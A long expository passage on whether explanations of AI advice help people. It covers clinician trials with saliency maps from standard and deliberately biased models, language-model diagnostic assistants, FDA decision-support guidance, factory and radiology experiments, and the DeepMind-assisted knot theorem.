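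Nobody has yet tested whether people who receive a card draw fewer wrong conclusions, and Günther and colleagues leave that question to future work. They argue that applicants make the three assumptions, but they did not ask any applicants. They cite earlier research in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when these came with a range of values. The German card also omits how long the bank will keep using the same model. An applicant who needs two years to save $10,000 could meet every condition on her card and still face a different model when she reapplies.

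## Hospital clinicians given a biased diagnostic model

A doctor can compare a model's advice with the patient's symptoms, test results and X-rays, whereas a refused loan applicant has little besides the lender's explanation to go on. If a saliency map shows that the model used the wrong part of an X-ray, the doctor can ignore its advice and rely on the other evidence. In December 2023, the medical journal JAMA published a randomised test of this idea, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan.

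### Nine patients with respiratory failure

The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. The case notes covered symptoms, a physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had contributed, since a patient can have more than one.

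According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI to measure how well participants did alone, six came with a model's predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a saliency map with each prediction and 231 to see predictions only. In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a standard model trained to be reasonably accurate, and in the other three from a deliberately biased one.

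Each biased model was systematically wrong about one of three diseases, and participants saw standard predictions for the other two. One model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as very likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registration. A third was biased about COPD.

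The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows how the age bias looked on screen. The team had trained a model to estimate age from X-rays and presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. On the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia, the attribution map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of old age. The standard model's map of a patient who did have pneumonia highlighted part of a lung. The bone map was probably faithful, because bones are useful for estimating age, so a better attribution method would not have given participants a clearer warning.

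### The effect on accuracy

Working alone, participants got 73% of the diagnoses right. Their accuracy with each model, and the change from 73% in percentage points, were:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the 4.4-point gain and the 11.3-point loss were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. The 9.1-point loss is also very unlikely to be due to chance, since it is twice as large as the significant gain in the same group. The 2.9-point gain is the least certain of the four.

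The effect of the maps is the difference between the two columns. With the biased model it was 2.2 points, which was not significant according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With the standard model it was 1.5 points, so it was probably not significant either. Small effects like these are not unusual. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

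Most of the damage came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, as one would expect from models that exaggerated the likelihood of disease in older or heavier patients. The maps did little to prevent the damage, but they do not seem to have increased overreliance, unlike the explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants with maps did slightly better with both models.

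With maps, participants gained 4.4 points from standard advice and lost 9.1 from biased advice, so by a rough calculation, using AI would do more harm than good if more than about a third of cases received biased advice. Without maps, the threshold is about a fifth, but the gap between the two depends on the uncertain effect of the maps. Even below these thresholds, a model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 could improve a hospital's overall accuracy while making diagnoses worse for those patients.

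### Why the maps did not warn clinicians

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had deliberately made the biased models' maps obvious by highlighting only areas unrelated to the disease. They had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. In the university's account, she says that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". Participants had to know that the colours marked what the model had used, rather than where it had found disease. They then had to realise that a model relying on bones had no good grounds for diagnosing pneumonia, and disregard its advice.

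AuntMinnie reports that only 31.6% of participants had used decision-support tools before, and that 66.7% did not know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic traits. Someone who has never heard of such a bias might take highlighted bones for a harmless quirk, or assume the model had detected something a person would miss. A warning might have helped, as it did for some participants in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study.

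However, more experience with saliency maps would not necessarily make people more suspicious, because the maps can also highlight things a model does not use, like the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' study. A clinician who had often seen maps highlight irrelevant areas when the prediction was correct would have some reason to ignore them.

Participants also saw only three cases with biased predictions, too few to reveal a pattern. An age bias is easiest to recognise when a model repeatedly diagnoses pneumonia in old people who turn out not to have it. A doctor on a real ward might not learn the correct diagnosis until much later, if at all, but a developer can look for the pattern across thousands of patients. Jabbour therefore recommends testing models carefully for bias before hospitals use them, as the dermatologists' audit attempted to do.

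The study was an online survey, which limits how far its results apply to hospitals. Participants could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might have exposed a wrong prediction. They also had less at stake than they would with a real patient. Both differences suggest that doctors might do better in practice. But hospital doctors often work under time pressure, which Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors warned in a JAMA editorial would probably make such errors worse. The participants were also younger than clinicians in general. No radiologists took part, and they might have understood the maps better.

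### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't recognise bad advice, a system could try to hide it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine states. The patients again had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians also chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. One group saw every prediction, while for the other group the system replaced its wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

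On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. When they saw the wrong predictions, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. Hiding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed, particularly clinicians who had not used AI in their own practice.

This is surprising, because everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Some may still have taken the absence of a positive prediction as reassurance. Undertreating respiratory failure may be more dangerous than overtreating it, so hiding predictions is not necessarily safer. A real system would also be worse at choosing which predictions to hide, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong ones.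 To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up 11% of those hidden.

### Eye-tracking in a simulated intensive care unit

Accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians ignored an explanation or studied it and drew the wrong conclusion. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while treating a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experimenter playing a nurse asked each physician to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation and could change the doses.

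Four explanations appeared on the screen beside each recommendation, covering similar training cases, the most important features, predicted mortality, and how the system rated the recommended dose against other doses. The recommendations and explanations were invented for the experiment but imitated those of real systems.

Physicians looked at the AI screen significantly more often when its recommendation was unsafe. Their eyes settled on it 962 times on average in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. The average for each explanation was 94 in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, which was not clearly different. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe advice, but acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a moderate effect.

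The physicians seem to have noticed unsafe doses from the recommendation itself, probably because they knew what a reasonable dose looked like. They had also chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two. In the Michigan study, a false prediction of pneumonia in an 85-year-old would have looked much less strange than an unsafe dose.

Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at each one. A hospital that chose explanations by asking its staff which were useful could therefore end up with ones they hardly read. Eye-tracking also has limits, since a physician can look at an explanation for a long time without understanding it.

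### Assistants that explain themselves in words

Diagnostic assistants built on language models can explain their diagnoses in sentences, which a doctor can read without learning what the colours on a heat map mean. The doctor can also check the reasons given. If an assistant diagnoses pneumonia because of a fever and a cough, the doctor can see whether the patient has them.

But an explanation can be accurate about the patient without being faithful to the model. Suppose an assistant diagnosed pneumonia in an 85-year-old mainly because of her age. It could cite her cough and breathlessness, which are also symptoms of heart failure. This text would contain no clue to the bias, unlike a heat map that highlighted her bones.

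*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation, continually updates a list of possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and suggests questions and examinations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose answers came from a language model. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and randomly assigned the assistant to some of the consultations.

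Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a statistically significant improvement. The correct diagnosis was listed first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The comparison probably favours the assistant, because doctors working without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

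Doctors sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having seen its answer, and counting those cases as overreliance would exaggerate the AI's influence. The researchers therefore also ran the assistant in the background of the consultations in which doctors could not see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations where the doctor could not see the assistant and 55.8% where the doctor could. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of how often the assistant led doctors into error, but it was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to show whether the effect is real or how large it might be.

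*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting an assistant's reasons and varied how often the assistant was wrong. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, using explanations in the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the key evidence highlighted. They chose the right diagnosis out of three in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable assistant and 95.5% with the less reliable one, a significant difference. The form of the explanation made no significant difference, but accuracy was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

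The doctors trusted highlighted text most and liked it best, although decision trees took the least mental effort. Chu and colleagues had predicted that highlighted text would be the least trusted.

Neither experiment compared an assistant that gives reasons with the same assistant giving only its conclusions, so neither shows what the reasons contributed. Trials of language-model assistants in general have had mixed results. Cusacovich and colleagues cite one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning and a later one that found a modest benefit on patient-care tasks. They suggest that training doctors to use AI, or building it into a structured process, may matter more than access alone.

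The harm from overreliance also depends on how often the model is wrong. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of a model that reads tissue slides. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those, adopting the model's error made the pathologist less accurate. That is one in ten of the model's mistakes, but 0.2% of all diagnoses. A more accurate model reduces total harm even if doctors get no better at spotting its mistakes. But that is less reassuring when the remaining mistakes all affect the same kind of patient, as they would with an age bias.

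### The American rule on reviewing the basis for advice

American law gives some developers a reason to explain their software's advice. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Exempt software avoids the requirements that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets for devices, which can include review before sale. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and explains the four conditions for the exemption:

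1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

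The Michigan study does not directly test the exemption, because its model analysed X-rays and would fail the first condition however good its explanations were. It does test the assumption behind the fourth condition, that clinicians will not depend too much on advice if they can see its basis. The biased maps openly showed the basis for the model's advice, and clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

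The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The 2026 version adds that developers should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. This information is broader than a saliency map and probably more useful, since a doctor might learn that nobody had tested the software on patients over 80. But a developer could supply all of it without showing that the reasons given for a particular patient were the ones the model used.

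In its guidance, the FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition for exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that people are more prone to automation bias, its term for relying too much on an automated suggestion, when they must act urgently. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this.

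The 2022 version considered time pressure under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving it to the fourth did not change the FDA's overall approach, and that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". FDA officials gave examples at a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth condition, but not every warning about the next 24 hours does. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

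At the same briefing, an official confirmed that software based on a language model may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. An assistant like the one in the Spanish study might therefore qualify in the United States if it met the other conditions and was not for urgent decisions. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the remaining conditions. One of its examples is software that suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results because the alternatives are very unlikely.

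Excluding urgent decisions is sensible, because clinicians cannot review reasons they have no time to read. But even with enough time, they may not recognise a bad reason. Under the guidance, developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that their software meets the fourth condition, but officials said at the briefing that the FDA has no specific recommendations on what to measure. The Spanish study's method would be a good choice. A developer could give clinicians some cases in which the software is wrong, show its advice and reasons to only half of the clinicians, and measure how much more often that half makes the software's mistake.

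## Factory inspectors and radiologists given saliency maps

To find out what an explanation adds to a model's advice, researchers have to give everyone the same advice but only some people the explanation. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) did this with factory workers and with radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Saliency maps made both the workers and the radiologists more accurate.

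### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The factory experiment took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The 48 workers in the final analysis averaged almost 14 years of experience. A model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a map highlighting places where the board differed from a faultless one.

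In 2024, 113 American radiologists did a similar task online. They looked for lung lesions, which are often small and easy to miss, in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays had at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw the model's score, and a random subset also saw saliency maps.

Because defects and lesions were rare, Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages a person's accuracy on images that show a defect or lesion and their accuracy on images that don't. Someone who approved every board would score 50%.

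| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Score and map | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Gain from the map | 7.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Model alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |

Both gains were statistically significant. People spent about 5 seconds on each board and 10 on each X-ray, with or without the maps. When the researchers repeated the factory task with inexperienced people recruited online, the maps raised accuracy by 6.3 points.

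Both groups with maps performed slightly better than the model alone, and 73% of the factory workers with maps outperformed it. But every participant saw the model's score, so the experiments cannot show complementary performance, which also requires a person and the model together to outperform the person alone.

Whether the radiologists with maps outperformed the model depends on the measure. The published rates imply that they judged about 79% of the 50 X-rays correctly, while the model judged 90% correctly. The radiologists found more of the lesions (90% against 71%) but raised many more false alarms. Balanced accuracy favours them because it gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without. This weighting is reasonable because missing a lesion is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

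### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A saliency map can help someone accept a model's correct advice or reject its incorrect advice. The factory workers improved at both, but the radiologists improved only at accepting correct advice.

| | Score only | Score and map |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers who overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% |
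| Radiologists who followed right advice | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists who overruled wrong advice | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct advice, even in the factory. Judging by its accuracy, the model was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. For the average worker, the maps therefore prevented about ten errors on boards the model classified correctly and about half an error on those it got wrong. For the average radiologist, they prevented about four errors where the model was right and added about a third of an error where it was wrong. With so few wrong predictions, that increase may be due to chance.

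In their defence of post hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues cite the radiologists' gain and attribute it partly to experts being more likely to overrule wrong predictions when they have maps. That was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had maps, which weakens this argument.

Maps had a smaller effect, 1.5 points, in the hospital study by Jabbour and colleagues. Senoner and colleagues suggest that participants in that study may have lost trust in all the maps because they also saw maps from biased models.

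### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Saliency maps added almost nothing to the accuracy of the 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked them to judge from 25 brain scans whether each patient had a glioblastoma, the highest grade of this type of tumour, or a lower-grade one. The surgeons judged each scan alone, again after seeing a model's prediction, and again after seeing a saliency map. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and then to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not significant. The model alone scored 88.0%, and the surgeons did not significantly exceed that with either kind of help.

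The surgeons' comments suggest the problem was that they could see where the model had found something important, but not what it had found or why that implied a particular grade. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted area meant dead tissue inside the tumour, but the map had not highlighted a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere. The problem is unlikely to be an unfaithful map, because the researchers had tested 16 methods and chosen the most faithful.

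The design may have understated the maps' value. Surgeons always saw the map last, after giving two answers, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

### The arithmetic of complementary performance

Whether a person and a model can do better together depends on how often each is wrong, how often they are wrong about the same cases, and how often the person picks the right answer when they disagree. Suppose a doctor working alone would be wrong about 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a model about 10, and both about the same 5. They then disagree on 20 cases, and the model is right in 15 of these. If the doctor always keeps an answer that the model agrees with, the number of errors they make together is

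errors = b + (1 − q) × d

where b is the number of cases both get wrong, d is the number of disagreements, and q is the share of disagreements in which the doctor picks the right answer. If q is 80%, they make 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 errors, one fewer than the model alone. A doctor who always sided with the model would be right in 75% of disagreements, so the doctor has to do better than that for the pair to beat the model.

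The more their errors overlap, the harder this becomes:

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Right picks needed to beat the model | Errors if 80% of picks are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | More than 69% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 20 | More than 75% | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | More than 92% | 11.4 |

Jin and colleagues published the counts needed to apply this to the neurosurgeons. In 759 decisions, the surgeon's first answer and the model's were both right 576 times and both wrong 39 times. The model alone was right 94 times, and the surgeon alone 50 times. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of 94.9%, which left plenty of room for complementary performance.

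To beat the model, the surgeons needed to pick the right answer in more than 65% of the 144 disagreements. They did so in 54%. They kept their own answer in 42 of the 50 cases where only they were right, but switched to the model's in only 36 of the 94 where only it was right. Their main problem was therefore underreliance. (These pooled counts give slightly lower accuracies than the averages above, probably because surgeons who dropped out after a few scans count as much in an average as those who finished.)

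The maps then changed only 13 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. The surgeon and the model were both wrong in 47 decisions by that stage, and the map led the surgeon to the right answer in three of them.

### The quality of the medical evidence

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* considers the neurosurgeon study one of the most reliable of the 51 it covers. It rates eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 31 a high risk, although these add up to 52. About two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer. The review concludes that the evidence is "methodologically fragile".

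It also reports that explanations improved decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this directly. That count overstates the benefit because it includes the neurosurgeon study, in which almost all of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% came from the prediction. Several of the more reliable studies found no benefit. For example, 45 emergency physicians who received predictions with heat maps during routine work did not change their diagnoses of COVID-19. In a breast-cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

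The review finds explanations that show similar cases or counterfactual images more promising. In one study, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the largest study in this group, with 118 participants, mainly shows that people without medical expertise trusted counterfactual images more than heat maps and were more satisfied with them. The review does not include Senoner and colleagues' radiologists, who would have been one of its largest samples.

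### Results pooled across tasks

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers many tasks outside medicine and found that explanations had no significant effect on average. The result of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing.

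The finding on explanations comes from comparing results across different experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that varies only the explanation. The effects also differed between experiments far more than chance would produce. Explanations may therefore help in some tasks and do harm in others, even with an average effect close to zero.

Medical studies often report better results because they use the easier test of comparing people with AI to people without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found positive results in 76 of 87 such comparisons. Most of the people with AI could still have done worse than the AI alone.

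Bansal and colleagues noticed the same problem in earlier research on explanations. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people with the AI and explanations scored 75%. When an AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it does not help them recognise its mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' own study, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and explanations brought almost no net benefit because people accepted more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

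They also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and added reasons for its second choice when it was not. In a pilot study, showing reasons for both answers had reduced overreliance, probably because people who saw reasons for only one answer were less likely to look for evidence against it. The adaptive version did not significantly improve accuracy either.

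The radiologists' results follow the same pattern. With saliency maps, they followed the model's correct advice 9.7 percentage points more often and its wrong advice 6.9 points more often. This helped overall because the model was correct on about nine in ten X-rays. The maps could have done harm if the model had been less accurate.

Berger and colleagues' reanalysis linked explanations to better results when people also got feedback. They found no clear effect of feedback in studies without explanations. They also found that a typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

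### Explanations that make advice cheaper to check

One hypothesis is that an explanation improves decisions when it makes the advice easier to check than to work out afresh. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. An AI's claim that the maze has a way out is little help on its own, because people can check it only by solving the maze themselves. If the AI also highlights a path, they can check whether the path crosses a wall.

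Suppose solving a maze takes a minute and checking a path takes five seconds. Someone with 100 solvable mazes would need 100 minutes alone. If an AI proposes a path for each maze and 80 of the paths are valid, the person can check all 100 in about 8 minutes and solve the other 20 mazes in 20 minutes. The person gets every answer right in less than a third of the time.

Checking an explanation may verify only one kind of answer. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but if the path is invalid, the maze may still have one. Many predictions cannot be checked this way. For example, a list of the features that raised a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest does not show whether the defendant will be rearrested.

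Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. People and AI reached complementary performance in all five results where checking was possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also reached it with only the AI's prediction and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the studies, and deciding whether an explanation allows checking takes some judgement.

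The experiments with factory workers and radiologists appeared later, so they are a fairer test of the hypothesis. The factory results fit it well. Searching a whole circuit board takes time, but once a map highlights a spot, a worker can quickly see whether a component is missing there. This check requires little expertise, which would explain why inexperienced people gained almost as much. Being able to check quickly would also explain why workers rejected more of the model's wrong predictions.

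The neurosurgeons' results are also consistent with this. The hard part for them was grading the tumour, and a map of which parts of the scan mattered to the model did not make the grade easier to check.

The radiologists' gain is harder to explain this way. They found the same share of lesions with and without maps, and their entire gain came from clearing about four more of the 43 X-rays without lesions. A map can direct them to a suspected lesion, but it cannot prove that an X-ray has none. They seem more likely to have improved because they were more willing to follow the model, especially since they also followed more of its wrong advice.

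Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. A factory worker only needs to know whether the component is missing, whatever the model's reasons for flagging that spot. An unfaithful map could still mislead an auditor, who needs to know those reasons.

### When the model alone is better

Sometimes a model is much more accurate than the person it advises. For example, an AI system might diagnose 83% of very hard cases correctly, while physicians working without it get 36% right.

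With a gap this large, a physician has little room to improve on the system by choosing between its answer and their own. If their errors were independent, the physician alone would be right in about 6 cases out of 100 and the system alone in about 53. Physicians would have to choose the right answer in about nine in ten of these cases to match the system's accuracy. The room for improvement is probably even smaller, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too.

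Physicians also do not always make good use of a model that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. An explanation that persuaded the doctors to agree with GPT-4 more often would have raised their scores, but so would telling them to copy its answers.

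Collaboration may therefore require dividing the work between people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

AI can be valuable in breast screening even without complementary performance. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women reported by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it, but patients and hospitals benefited either way.

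Doctors can also do things that accuracy on written cases does not measure, such as finding out what a patient wants from treatment. A hospital may also want them to catch the model's occasional serious mistakes. An explanation that points to a checkable fact, such as a test result in the patient's record, should help doctors catch these mistakes more than a heat map that only makes the advice more persuasive.

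Relying on a better model may make doctors worse at catching its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after the change, so the AI may not have been the cause.

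## A theorem about knots and chess lessons for grandmasters

When a model is better than people at a task, people can try to learn from it instead of just following its advice. In 2021, an explanation of a neural network led mathematicians to a new theorem about knots. Later, four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

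### Two ways to measure a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could pull one into the shape of the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that doesn't change when someone pulls the knot into a new shape, so two knots with different values of an invariant must be different.

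One invariant, the signature, is always an even number. Mathematicians calculate it from a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a bent wire, by recording how loops on that surface link with one another.

Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the knot has exactly one natural geometry, called hyperbolic, so its volume and certain lengths within it are invariants. Close to the knot, this space ends in a tube whose flat surface unrolls into a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and the other goes once around it. If we draw the first side horizontally, we can describe the parallelogram by that side's length, λ, and the second side's horizontal and vertical extents, a and b.

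In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the geometric invariants were related to the signature, a connection nobody had known of. The team included mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney and researchers from the AI company DeepMind.

### From a prediction to a conjecture

They computed invariants for about 2.7 million knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline that ignored the geometry. When it was wrong, it was off by only 2, the smallest possible error because the signature is always even. This was good evidence that the signature and the geometry were related, but it did not show how.

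The researchers then used a simple feature attribution:

r(i) = average over all knots of | ∂L / ∂x(i) |

Here x(i) is one geometric input, L is the network's penalty for a wrong prediction, and the fraction is how fast the penalty changes when that input changes slightly. The inputs λ, a and b stood out. To check this, the researchers trained a new network on those three inputs alone, and it was about as accurate as the original.

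The remaining step, from three numbers to a formula, was human work. The mathematicians combined the numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = λa / (a² + b²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. If you start on a line that goes once around the tube and walk straight ahead, at right angles to it, until you meet the line again, you will have gone once along the knot and some number of times around it. That number, with a suitable sign, is the slope.

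Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −16 |

The slope is usually close to twice the signature. Halving it and rounding to the nearest even number gives 0 for the stevedore knot, which is correct, and −10 for the other knot, whose signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the network with all its inputs. The researchers therefore conjectured that the gap between the two quantities is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

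| 2 × signature − slope | < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the same for every knot.

### Counterexamples and a proof

Several large datasets supported this conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians suspected that certain knots made from braids might violate it, generated about 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples. Random sampling had missed these because they are atypical.

Adding twists to a knot shows why the conjecture fails for every choice of constants. Take a knot in which three strands run side by side in the same direction, and add full twists to those strands. Each twist lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap between them grows by roughly 1 per twist. The volume never exceeds a fixed limit, so after enough twists the gap is larger than any bound based on volume alone.

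The corrected statement adds another of the geometric inputs, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. Heavy twisting creates such a part. The final theorem is that some constant c exists for which every hyperbolic knot satisfies

| 2 × signature − slope | ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The largest c that any knot in the data required was about 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough for all knots. The injectivity radius is rarely very small, so the bound is useful for most knots.

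The proof has three main steps:

1. Divide the space around the knot into tetrahedra. They have to be small enough to fit the narrowest part, so the number needed is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius.
2. Use the tetrahedra to build a surface that has the knot as its edge. The edge twists around the knot by the even number closest to the slope, and the complexity of the surface is limited by the number of tetrahedra.
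3. Apply an older theorem by Gordon and Litherland, which makes it possible to calculate the signature from any such surface. The result is half the number of twists plus a correction that cannot exceed the number of independent loops on the surface.

None of these steps mentions the network. The theorem would be just as secure if the attribution had been a lucky guess.

### Whether simpler statistics would have done

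In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis divides the knot project into 11 steps and says only two used machine learning. Those two steps showed that the signature could be predicted and reduced the inputs to three. People or ordinary mathematical software did the rest. He argues that neural networks are most useful for images and text, where thousands of inputs matter in complicated ways. The knot problem had about a dozen inputs, a simple relationship and millions of examples, so he thinks conventional statistics would probably have worked.

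Davis did not run the alternative analysis, but his argument is convincing. There are only 220 ways to choose three inputs from 12, so a program could have tried each one with a fast conventional method. *KAN* (2024), which introduced a more readable type of network, later recovered the result with much smaller networks and found a formula using only λ and a that was right 77.8% of the time. The two projects reached different results on whether a or b mattered more. Such a discrepancy would be a serious problem for someone refused a loan who had to rely on the ranking, but mathematicians could test both versions.

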